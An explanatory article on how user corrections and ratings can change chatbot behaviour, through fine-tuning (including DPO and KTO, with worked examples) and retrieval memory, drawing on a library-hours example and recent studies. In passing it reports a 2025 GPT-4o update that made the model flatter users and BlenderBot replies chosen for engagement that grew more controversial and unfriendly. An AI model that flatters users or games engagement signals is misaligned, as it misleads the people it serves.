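# Fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation as ways of letting user feedback change future chatbot behaviour

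## How a chatbot can change after users correct it

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted by training on text until the model produces a sensible continuation of whatever text it receives. Users often tell chatbots that an answer is wrong. Fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) are the two main ways in which that feedback can change later answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes the numbers. A RAG system stores the feedback as text, searches it when a new question arrives, and adds whatever it finds to the text the model receives, without changing the numbers.

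Suppose a town library's website has a chatbot built on a model rented from a large AI company. A visitor asks when the library closes on Friday. The chatbot answers 8, which is the closing time from Monday to Thursday, and the visitor correctly replies that the library closes at 6 on Friday. The chatbot apologises and gives the correct time for the rest of the conversation. The next morning, someone else asks the same question and the chatbot answers 8 again.

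### Why the correction disappears

A model's weights are the numbers inside it. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Anything specific to a conversation reaches the model as context, which is the text it is given when it answers. This text consists of the conversation so far, any instructions from the operator, and anything the system has looked up. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, calls context a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on.

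The model also keeps no record from one answer to the next. Anthropic describes the interface through which other firms' programs use Claude as stateless by default, so the program must send the full conversation history with every request. If the library's chatbot works this way, its website sends the original question, the wrong answer, the visitor's correction and the newest question together every time, which is why the chatbot gets Friday right for the rest of the conversation. When the visitor closes the window, the next conversation starts with an empty history, and the chatbot answers 8 again for whatever reason it did the first time. The correction can be lost even within one conversation, because the context has a maximum size and systems condense earlier turns as a long conversation approaches it.

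The 8 could have come from the chatbot's weights, as a guess based on usual library hours, or from its context, if somebody had pasted an outdated page of opening hours into its instructions. In the second case, editing the page would fix the error without any learning from users. A visitor's reply rarely shows which source the error came from.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives the usual reasons why operators don't let a model adjust its weights as soon as a user corrects it: training needs its own computing infrastructure, it can damage abilities the model already had, and every update requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks. The three work for a company that makes memory software, so they have an interest in alternatives to retraining, but these drawbacks are not controversial. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) expands on the need for new checks. Between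 its release and its retirement, a model accumulates benchmark results, reviews by testers who tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes an external sign-off. All of these refer to one specific set of weights, so strictly they no longer describe the model once its weights change.

Some research systems train on live conversations. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that trains in the background while the model keeps answering, and swaps in the new weights only at set boundaries. Even then, whatever a user types, the model produces the next word with the weights from the last update.

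### What a user's reply contains

A correction is feedback that shows what was wrong with an answer or what the answer should have been. A sanction is a negative response meant to make the behaviour less likely in future, such as a thumbs-down or a complaint. Many corrections are also sanctions. If a chatbot gives a closing time of 8 and a user replies "It closes at 6", the reply both expresses disapproval and supplies a better answer. A bare thumbs-down expresses only disapproval. It counts against 8 but doesn't show whether the chatbot should say 5, 6, 7 or 9 instead, or tell everyone to ring the front desk.

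Wang and colleagues base their training method on nearly the same division. From each user reply they take an evaluative signal, which is whether the last action was good, bad or neither, and, where there is one, a directive signal about how the action should have been different. Their example of a reply with both is "you should have checked the file first". A reply like "thanks, looks good" has only the evaluative signal. They note that almost every reply offers some evaluation, but usable directions are much rarer.

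Detailed corrections can be much more useful than simple reports of success or failure, at least under good conditions. Tablan and colleagues gave an AI agent 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second version was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a note. After a failure, the researchers let it record only what to avoid, since it couldn't know what would have worked. Its success rate per attempt was 1.6 times the baseline. A third version also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure, and its success rate was 2.6 times the baseline. The experiment makes both kinds of feedback look somewhat more useful than they would be in practice, because the benchmark's scoring program supplied them without error,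 the correction was a complete worked solution, and the agent then faced the same task again. A library visitor might type a four-word correction, and it might be wrong. Still, the more detailed feedback helped more, as one would expect, and both kinds improved the agent's results without changing the model's weights.

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, for example by rating an answer or reporting it through a button. Feedback is implicit when it has to be inferred, for example from a user rephrasing the question, sounding irritated or leaving. The visitor's "it closes at 6" is implicit feedback, even though its meaning is plain to a human reader. It is an ordinary chat message, so a person or program has to recognise it as a correction before it can change anything.

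### The closing time on its way through the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. For the library's correction to change the chatbot through fine-tuning, someone has to collect the conversation, turn it into a training example, run the training, test the new version and replace the old one with it. The training method depends on whether the example contains a better answer or only a rating.

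The people who train the model may never receive the conversation containing the correction, and if they do, they can misread it. Some users also can't tell that a correction is needed. A visitor who doesn't know the opening hours will thank the chatbot for the wrong answer and turn up on Friday at 7. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports this problem with small models fine-tuned every night on the day's apparently successful attempts. In one experiment, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The program that judged their reactions read them correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had said thank you. Other users leave without commenting. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose developers keep explicit criticism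 for training but discard cases where the shopper changed the subject or gave up, because these reveal little about the quality of the recommendation.

During training, one conversation about one library is a tiny part of the data, and may have no effect on the model's answers. The correction may also change answers it was not meant to change, which is called overgeneralisation. The model uses the same weights to answer every question, so training it to answer "6" for Fridays can also change its answer for Thursdays, or for the library in the next town. Further training can also cause forgetting, where the model gets worse at something it did well before.

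Last, the new version has to pass its tests and go into service, and the time this takes varies widely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released five major updates to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. For each update, staff trained the model on examples of ideal responses, then had it write its own answers and made the higher-rated ones more likely. They then tested the candidate with automated evaluations, hands-on use and a trial with a small number of users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the software company Cursor can turn its users' reactions into a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens (fragments of words) from user interactions and adjusts all the weights. The paper adds that the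 signal is noisy and that large batches are needed to see progress. Such fast updates therefore help with habits that thousands of users run into, such as careless edits to code, but probably do very little to correct a single library's Friday hours.

### The closing time on its way through a store

RAG means searching a store of texts for passages relevant to a question and adding them to the context before the model answers. In *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) call the knowledge in the weights implicit memory and the searchable store explicit memory. They say the store's advantage is that it supplies specific, current facts without slow, expensive retraining. The store usually holds documents, such as the library's own web pages. If it holds past corrections instead, it is a feedback memory.

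In the library example, the system could add a line to the store after the conversation, such as "According to a visitor, the library closes at 6 on Fridays." When the next person asks about Friday, the system finds the line and adds it to the context, and the model uses it to answer. This requires no training, and the change can take effect within minutes.

Retrieval has different weak points from fine-tuning. The system may never store the correction if it doesn't identify the reply as worth keeping. It may also store it incorrectly. For example, "the library closes at 6", without the detail that this applies only on Friday, would make the answers wrong for four other days. The search may also miss the correction. Somebody who asks "can I drop off my books after work tomorrow?" has mentioned neither Friday nor closing, and if the search finds nothing, the model answers as it did before,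 because its weights have not changed. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, the agent sees a stored lesson only if it initiates a search for one. Even if the search succeeds, the context may contain both the visitor's correction and an official page that gives the closing time as 8, and the answer may follow either.

Storing the closing time as a line of text does have the advantage that a librarian can read it, check it against the sign on the door, and delete it, whereas no one can open a model's weights and find where the closing time is stored.

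### One user or everyone

Retrieval and fine-tuning can each change a chatbot for one user or for many, although the best-known products use retrieval for personal changes and fine-tuning for collective ones. In the banking experiment, every connected agent shares the same retrieval store, across users and even across different models. Kongsilp trains a small add-on set of weights meant for one person's device, and Wang and colleagues fine-tune assistants towards the preferences of individual users.

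The library case shows why it matters whether a correction is stored for one visitor or shared with everyone. A corrected closing time has to reach other visitors to be useful, because the person who supplied it already knows it. But sharing corrections also spreads false ones, whether they are mistakes or pranks. A preference, such as a request for shorter answers, is better stored only for the visitor who expressed it, since it shouldn't be imposed on everyone else.

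### What current products do

The large consumer chatbots combine a memory for each user with periodic training on data from many users. Microsoft's Copilot has one control for what it remembers about a user and another for whether Microsoft trains its models on that user's conversations.

Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves memories for each user as a list of topics during conversations. The user can open a topic and correct it, and the correction applies to all later conversations. Each project has its own memory, however, so a correction may not carry over everywhere, even for the same user. Claude can also search a paying user's past chats, and Anthropic identifies this search as RAG. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists a wider range of sources, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom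 instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It warns that memory does not keep every detail and that ChatGPT selects what is relevant to a response. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that eligible users can edit a summary of what Gemini has gathered about them.

This memory mainly covers the user's work, their preferences, and the people and places in their life. It is unclear whether it would store a remark about a library's hours. Removing information can take more than one step. OpenAI says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that the option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to the information but leaves its source in place.

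On the collective side, OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. Even if a user has opted out, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows OpenAI to use the entire conversation for training. Anthropic states in *Is my data used for model training?* that it may train on chats from consumer accounts if the user allows it. Clicking either thumb lets Anthropic store the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, and possibly train on it. A rating therefore often comes with the surrounding conversation, which may contain a correction. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate, low in quality or harmful, and suggest better ones, in effect supplying corrections that users left out. Google uses these suggestions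 to improve later responses.

For personal accounts with the training setting switched on, OpenAI may use what ChatGPT remembers about a user, as well as the user's chats, to improve its models. Training changes the default model for everyone at once. An April 2025 update that drew partly on thumbs ratings made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

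None of these companies promises that a particular correction will enter training, or that it will change the answer if it does. Both are even less likely for the library, because its chatbot runs on a business product. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. An organisation that builds on its models can choose to share feedback, but OpenAI shows the thumbs-down button only to the organisation's own members, on a test page for developers that library visitors don't see. Anthropic may train on its commercial customers' chats when somebody sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or the customer otherwise allows it. Unless the library has arranged something else, the closing time that the visitor corrected in the website's chat box is stored only in the library's own logs, if the library keeps any.

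## Reading corrections and complaints in user data

Suppose the library does keep its chat logs, and a member of staff wants to find and use the visitor's remark about Friday. The logs contain thousands of messages, mostly questions about opening hours, lost cards and the printer. A few conversations have a rating. In others, a complaint or correction appears unmarked in the middle of ordinary chat. Before fine-tuning or retrieval can use any of this, a person or a program has to work out which messages are feedback, which answer each one refers to, whether the user was pleased, and whether the point matters to anyone else.

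### Ratings and reports

Explicit feedback is the easier kind to recognise. It is usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which often opens a form with preset complaints and a comment box. Some products have a separate route for reporting harmful or illegal content. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. These nearly always invited negative feedback, but invited positive feedback much less often or in less detail.

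*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever use the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and those few may not resemble the rest. To find out what puts people off, Frik and colleagues had 24 eBay employees assess existing feedback tools, then watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Some products hide the buttons in a menu or show them only when the pointer passes over the answer. Feedback forms rarely mention any benefit to the person filling them in, and a promise to "improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company. Some of the eBay users thought their feedback was valuable but doubted that anyone would read it or fix the problem.

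When the researchers asked users to imagine a more serious problem, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for a "report" option or customer support instead of using the thumbs buttons, which they saw as a simple vote. A company that counts only thumbs-down ratings could therefore miss some of its chatbot's worst failures.

A thumbs-down alone is also hard to act on because its target can be unclear. The users disagreed about whether it referred to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. Frik and colleagues recommend offering six to eight preset complaints, letting people choose several, and adding an optional text box. The presets help a company send the complaint to the right team, and the text supplies the details. The wording of the presets needs testing, because the employees struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and users mostly took "unsafe"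 to mean physical danger. Every step after the vote should stay optional, since users who think they have to explain may leave without voting.

eBay funded this research, employs two of its four authors and reviewed the manuscript. The users were also reacting to imaginary problems. The study is therefore better evidence of what confuses or discourages people than of how many more would respond to a better form.

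### Feedback inside the conversation

Users also react in the chat itself, as the library visitor did. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sort these reactions into five categories, four of them negative. One of the three read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 different models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. The table gives the number of cases in each category, with examples of how a visitor might react to being told that the library closes at 8 on Friday.

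| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "What time do you shut on *Fridays*?" | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, it closes at 6 on Fridays." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure that's for Friday?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Great, thank you." | 9 |

Only the second category reliably includes information about how to fix the answer. A rephrased question can still help with training, because if the chatbot does better the second time, its two answers can be paired as a worse and a better example. A request for clarification is the mildest complaint, as the answer may have been on the right track. Praise is rare, probably because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest, users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it.

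Researchers don't agree on what to call these remarks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat them as explicit, because the words express the feedback. Most later work calls them implicit, because the user was chatting, not filling in a rating. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a program that scans conversations for unhappy users, counts abandoning a session as an explicit signal and repeating a question as an implicit one. Figures for "implicit feedback" from different papers may therefore refer to different things.

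### Finding it with a second model

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so researchers use another language model to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, each conversation and the definitions of the five categories, and instructed it to copy out and label every passage of feedback. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages, which removed anything the model had invented.

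From the conversations the researcher had read by hand, the model returned 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 genuine instances of feedback. It therefore found a little over half of the feedback, but more than half of the passages it returned were something else. It put only 38 in the right category, although it never labelled praise as complaint. Some of its errors were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked, received a general description, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this a request for clarification, but the researcher considered it a new question.

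The definitions were essential. When the researchers removed them and asked for any passage showing how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched. It often picked the user's opening request, which came before the chatbot had answered. With the definitions, the method produced about 174,000 examples from the full collection, with roughly 15 negative examples for every positive one.

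Mixtral is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but the task is difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then tested GPT-4o-mini on them with an improved prompt. The model chose the correct label 49% of the time and detected 36% of the feedback. Even the human labellers sometimes disagreed. Their agreement on the detailed categories had a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

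Human labellers also have to guess what the user thought. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They tested whether a model could detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. On a scale where random guessing scores 17.8 and perfect detection scores 100, GPT-5.1 scored about 26 and the best method about 33.

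Showing GPT-5.1 the chatbot's previous answer as well lowered its score to about 20. In one example that Saito and colleagues examined, the user had moved on to another part of a programming task, and the model seems to have mistaken the change of subject for annoyance. Some other methods improved when they could compare the message with the user's previous one. One user had asked for an Instagram profile text and then replied only "SHORTER". The dataset has only 107 conversations, so the exact scores may not be reliable. Still, they suggest that many dissatisfied users write nothing that shows their dissatisfaction.

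### Silence and politeness

If unhappy users often don't complain, a system can't treat the absence of complaints as approval. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often this happens. They used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 63% of 100,000 of these conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, often because they had accepted a confident wrong answer or had left. Only 12% of the failures were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

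The 79% needs qualification. Nearly two thirds of the conversations consisted of one question and one answer, so there was no later message in which the user could complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which is still a lot of failures to miss. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the questions and found far fewer failures, most of which were still invisible. But these were all single questions with no user present to react, so the failures could hardly have been visible. AI models supplied all the labels, and although two of them agreed on 94% of the labels for failure, this shows only that they were consistent, not that they were right.

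Thanks can also mislead. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, the simulated customers thanked the agent because they couldn't see that it had failed. Other people know it has failed but thank it out of politeness. Kongsilp trained a small separate model to classify users' reactions, and an early version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. The final version first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict, and records nothing if they didn't.

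Kongsilp tested these readers on a simulated shopping site, where the user could see what the agent had bought. An intermediate version still counted some attempts as successes when the user had politely given up, and of five agents that trained every night on the attempts it approved, three collapsed. With the final version, four of five agents performed for two weeks almost as well as agents trained on the true outcomes. But this version was so cautious, and approved so few attempts, that the agents slowly got worse. By day 60 they were no better than agents that judged their own work.

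### Counting behaviour instead of reading words

A developer can also use a simpler signal than what users meant, such as whether they kept talking. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, showed early on how much the choice of signal matters. They had 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot from Meta, along with what the users wrote next. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. BlenderBot then generated 20 possible replies at each point, and the system chose the one that the classifier scored highest. BlenderBot's weights stayed the same, so any difference came from the choice of signal.

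When the signal was that the user replied, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones rose from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected messages provoked people into replying again. When the signal was a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%.

An overall measure of quality might not have revealed the problem. Replies chosen to get at least 20 words back from the user were the most popular with human raters, who preferred them to the ordinary BlenderBot replies by 12 percentage points. But they were just as unfriendly as the replies chosen to get any response at all.

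BlenderBot was made for casual conversation, where a long chat might plausibly be a good one. For the library, treating length as a sign of quality would tend to reward wrong answers, because a visitor who receives the correct closing time has no reason to write again, while one who receives the wrong time may write back to dispute it.

### Feedback for everyone and feedback for one person

Once a system has found a genuine complaint, it still has to determine whether the complaint applies to other users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. This is a correction in the taxonomy, but the recipe wasn't wrong, and a chatbot that learned from this user to make all pasta vegan would annoy most other users.

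To filter the feedback, they show Gemini-3-Flash the conversation and the feedback, and ask whether the feedback would improve the answer for another user with the same question. Feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing essential information passes, while matters of taste, such as "make it shorter", and details of one person's situation are excluded. In real conversations, 47.9% of the negative feedback passed. The model classified the rest, more than half, as relevant only to the person who gave it.

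A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them. The annotator could see the model's decision and its reasons, which made agreement more likely than if the annotator had judged independently. The filter also can't check whether a correction is true. "It closes at 6 on Fridays" should pass, because it concerns a fact that every visitor needs, but a prankster's "it closes at 10" would probably pass for the same reason.

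### Whether the signal improves answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on this kind of feedback works. They fine-tuned three models on about 8,000 answers that users had praised, and a human rater preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the original models had no chat training. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest one on randomly chosen conversations instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. Most of the improvement evidently came from training on conversations of any kind, with a little more from choosing praised answers.

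Liu and colleagues found further reason to distrust praise. In the conversations they examined, users often praised a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints, considering both their content and the fact that users had complained.

The researchers took answers from LMSYS and WildChat that had drawn negative feedback and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of replacements. It wrote one set from the user's request alone and the other from the request, the rejected answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one set or the other. If the complaints contained useful information, the models trained on the second set should have done better.

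On MT-Bench, a test of 80 fairly short two-part questions, using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the other. Vicuna trained on WildChat data, for example, scored 6.86 out of 10 with the complaints and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, which consists of longer and more complex requests from real users, the complaints made the results worse in all four comparisons. Vicuna finished below its score before any training. Mistral improved either way, but reached only 31.8 with the WildChat complaints, compared with 51.7 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

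They also compared the replacements directly using a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer. For LMSYS, the replacement that used the complaint scored higher only 19% of the time. This rose to 48%, still no better than a tie, when the reward model was given the complaint.

In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such comparisons are at fault. To get answers with known errors, they took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model damage a good answer to each in four ways, such as reversing a cause and its effect or leaving out an essential step. The model also wrote the sort of short, casual correction that a user might type. Two models then tried to improve each damaged answer, with and without the correction. The larger one, Gemini-3-Flash, which had also damaged the answers, fixed 86.3% of the errors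 without the correction and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% without it and 80.8% with it.

Vaguer feedback helped less. In a smaller test, pointing out the problem without giving the solution raised Qwen's success rate by about 17 percentage points, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 10, compared with 32 for a full correction. The banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues showed the same pattern.

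The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The larger model resolved 70% of the complaints without the feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller model went from 26% to 53%. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then judged which of the two revised answers was better overall, and it usually chose the one written without the feedback. Even when only the answer written with feedback had resolved the complaint, Gemini chose that answer just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The researchers attribute this to the judge favouring polished style, and to models tending to miss the same errors when judging answers as when trying to improve them.

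The results from real conversations are less reliable than they look. Gemini-3.1-Pro also labelled which complaints each revision had resolved, and when human annotators checked a sample of these labels, the kappa between their labels and the model's was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the deliberately damaged answers. Kappa can be low when nearly all the labels are the same, but 0.24 is still weak support for the claim that resolved complaints rose from 70% to 89%. It also weakens the claim that the judge chose badly, because the researchers used the same doubtful labels to determine which answer it should have chosen. "Resolved" means only that the revision did what the user wanted, so the revision may still be incorrect if the user was mistaken.

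The damaged answers give firmer evidence on both points. The corrections clearly helped there, and when only one of the larger model's two revisions had fixed the error, the judge picked that revision just 54.6% of the time. So part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing result could come from how they scored the answers, especially in the direct comparisons.

But the two groups also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues put each correction in the model's context and asked it to repair the answer that the user had corrected, which is closer to what a feedback memory does than to fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues changed the weights and then tested the models on unrelated questions. A correction can easily help with the first task but not the second, since knowing when a library closes on Friday doesn't help a model solve a programming problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the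 benefit to carry over to training, but they did not train a model to test this.

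## Fine-tuning on ratings

Preference tuning is fine-tuning that uses ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to make approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. A developer can train the chatbot directly on the rated answers, or use the ratings to train a reward model and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Pairs of answers

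A language model gives every possible answer to a question some probability, and fine-tuning changes these probabilities. The model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgement about which is better. A thumbs-down rates only one answer, but a developer can collect pairs by showing some users two answers side by side, or by looking for conversations where a user rejected one answer and approved the next attempt.

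Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one pair, the DPO loss is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The $\theta$ stands for its weights.
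- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training began.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number, set by the developer, that controls how closely training holds the model to the reference.
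- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number $z$ into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the preferred answer is "It closes at 6 on Fridays" and the rejected one is "It closes at 8 on Fridays". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms equal 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693.

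An update then gives both answers a probability of 0.04. The preferred answer is now twice as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one half as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.693 and −0.693, which differ by 1.386. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.139, applying $\sigma$ gives 0.535, and the loss is $-\log 0.535$, or about 0.626. The loss has fallen, but the chatbot is still equally likely to say 8 or 6, so training has to continue.

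These comparisons start from the reference model. Any long answer has a tiny probability, because that probability is the product of many numbers below 1, so raw probabilities are a poor measure of what training has achieved. Dividing by the reference probability shows how far each answer's probability has moved. The reference also represents everything the model could do before this training. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective that rewards the model for answers people prefer and penalizes it for moving away from the reference, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers varied and stop it from collapsing onto a few that score well.

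This protection has a gap, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to each other. If the update had lowered both to 0.01, the fractions would be 0.5 and 0.125, their logarithms would again differ by 1.386, and the loss would still be 0.626. But the correct answer would be half as likely as before training, and the chatbot would give neither answer 98% of the time. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a well-documented tendency of DPO to push both probabilities towards zero in practice.

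### Single ratings

Most thumbs arrive one at a time, on answers to different questions. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for this kind of data. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimization after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. For one rated answer, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y - v(x,y)$$

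$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the user liked } y \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the user disliked } y \end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the same measure of movement as in DPO, and $v$ is the value the method assigns to the answer. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ determine how much liked ("desirable") and disliked ("undesirable") answers count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to $y$. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r_\theta$ over all the answers the model would now give. This average, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model.

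A liked answer's probability therefore has to rise by more than $z_0$, the model's general shift. If training raises that probability through a change that affects everything, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each question in a batch with the answer to a different question.

If a user gives the answer "8" a thumbs-down and training halves its probability from 0.08 to 0.04, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.483 (with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda_U = 1$ and, for simplicity, $z_0 = 0$). The freed 0.04 of probability has to go to other answers, but the loss does not favour 6 over 5 or 7.

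The two weights matter because real ratings are rarely balanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the liked answers together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the disliked ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about fifteen negative examples for every positive one in chat logs. With that ratio and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 15 and 22.5. Where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing excellent ones, as with toxic language, the disliked answers should get more weight.

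In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, KTO did as well as DPO or better, even when the researchers discarded 90% of the liked answers. In another test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on only one rated answer per question, 72% less data than DPO used. GPT-4 picked the fine-tuned model's answers over those in the original dataset 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, though the margins of error overlap. These results don't quite show that KTO works on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, because the researchers made most of their single ratings by splitting up existing pairs, so a "disliked" answer was only the less preferred of two.

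Ratings also contain mistakes and disagreements, which the two methods handle differently. When a rating strongly contradicts what the model has learned so far, KTO nearly ignores it. This helps if the user pressed the wrong button, but not if the rating was right and hard to learn from. DPO can produce a model that prefers a minority's answer if the reference model strongly favours that answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer "6" to "8", $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to say "8" as "6". By a formula that Ethayarajh and colleagues derive, the optimal model under DPO still says "8" more often, whereas KTO moves the model towards "6". Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and for noisy data, and think DPO may do better on pairs that are clean and consistent.

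Developers already use KTO on live products. *InitGen* (2026) describes an assistant that suggests questions when a user opens it. Its developers retrain it every day on new data about which suggestions people click. In a live comparison, their complete system, which uses a weighted form of KTO, had a click rate of 1.61%, compared with 0.95% for a version trained with standard KTO. But a click shows only that a suggestion looked interesting. It is much harder to learn from user behaviour whether an answer was correct.

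### What a rating leaves out

Suppose the library's chatbot says, "The library is on Mill Street. It closes at 8 on Fridays, and you can return books through the slot by the door at any time." A visitor presses thumbs-down. Only the 8 is wrong, but the loss depends only on the probability of the whole answer. Training reduces that probability by pushing down the probability of every token, including those in the correct address and the correct advice about returning books. The rating doesn't show whether the visitor objected to the time, the length or the tone, or was annoyed with the library itself.

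With many ratings, some of this averages out, because the address will also appear in answers that visitors liked, which raise its probability again. But the wrong closing time may also appear in liked answers, because some visitors won't know it is wrong.

Pairs of answers can locate an error more precisely. If two answers are identical until one has "6" and the other has "8", the shared opening contributes equally to both halves of the DPO loss and cancels out, so training acts only from the point where the answers differ. This is close to what a written correction provides, but someone has to produce the second answer.

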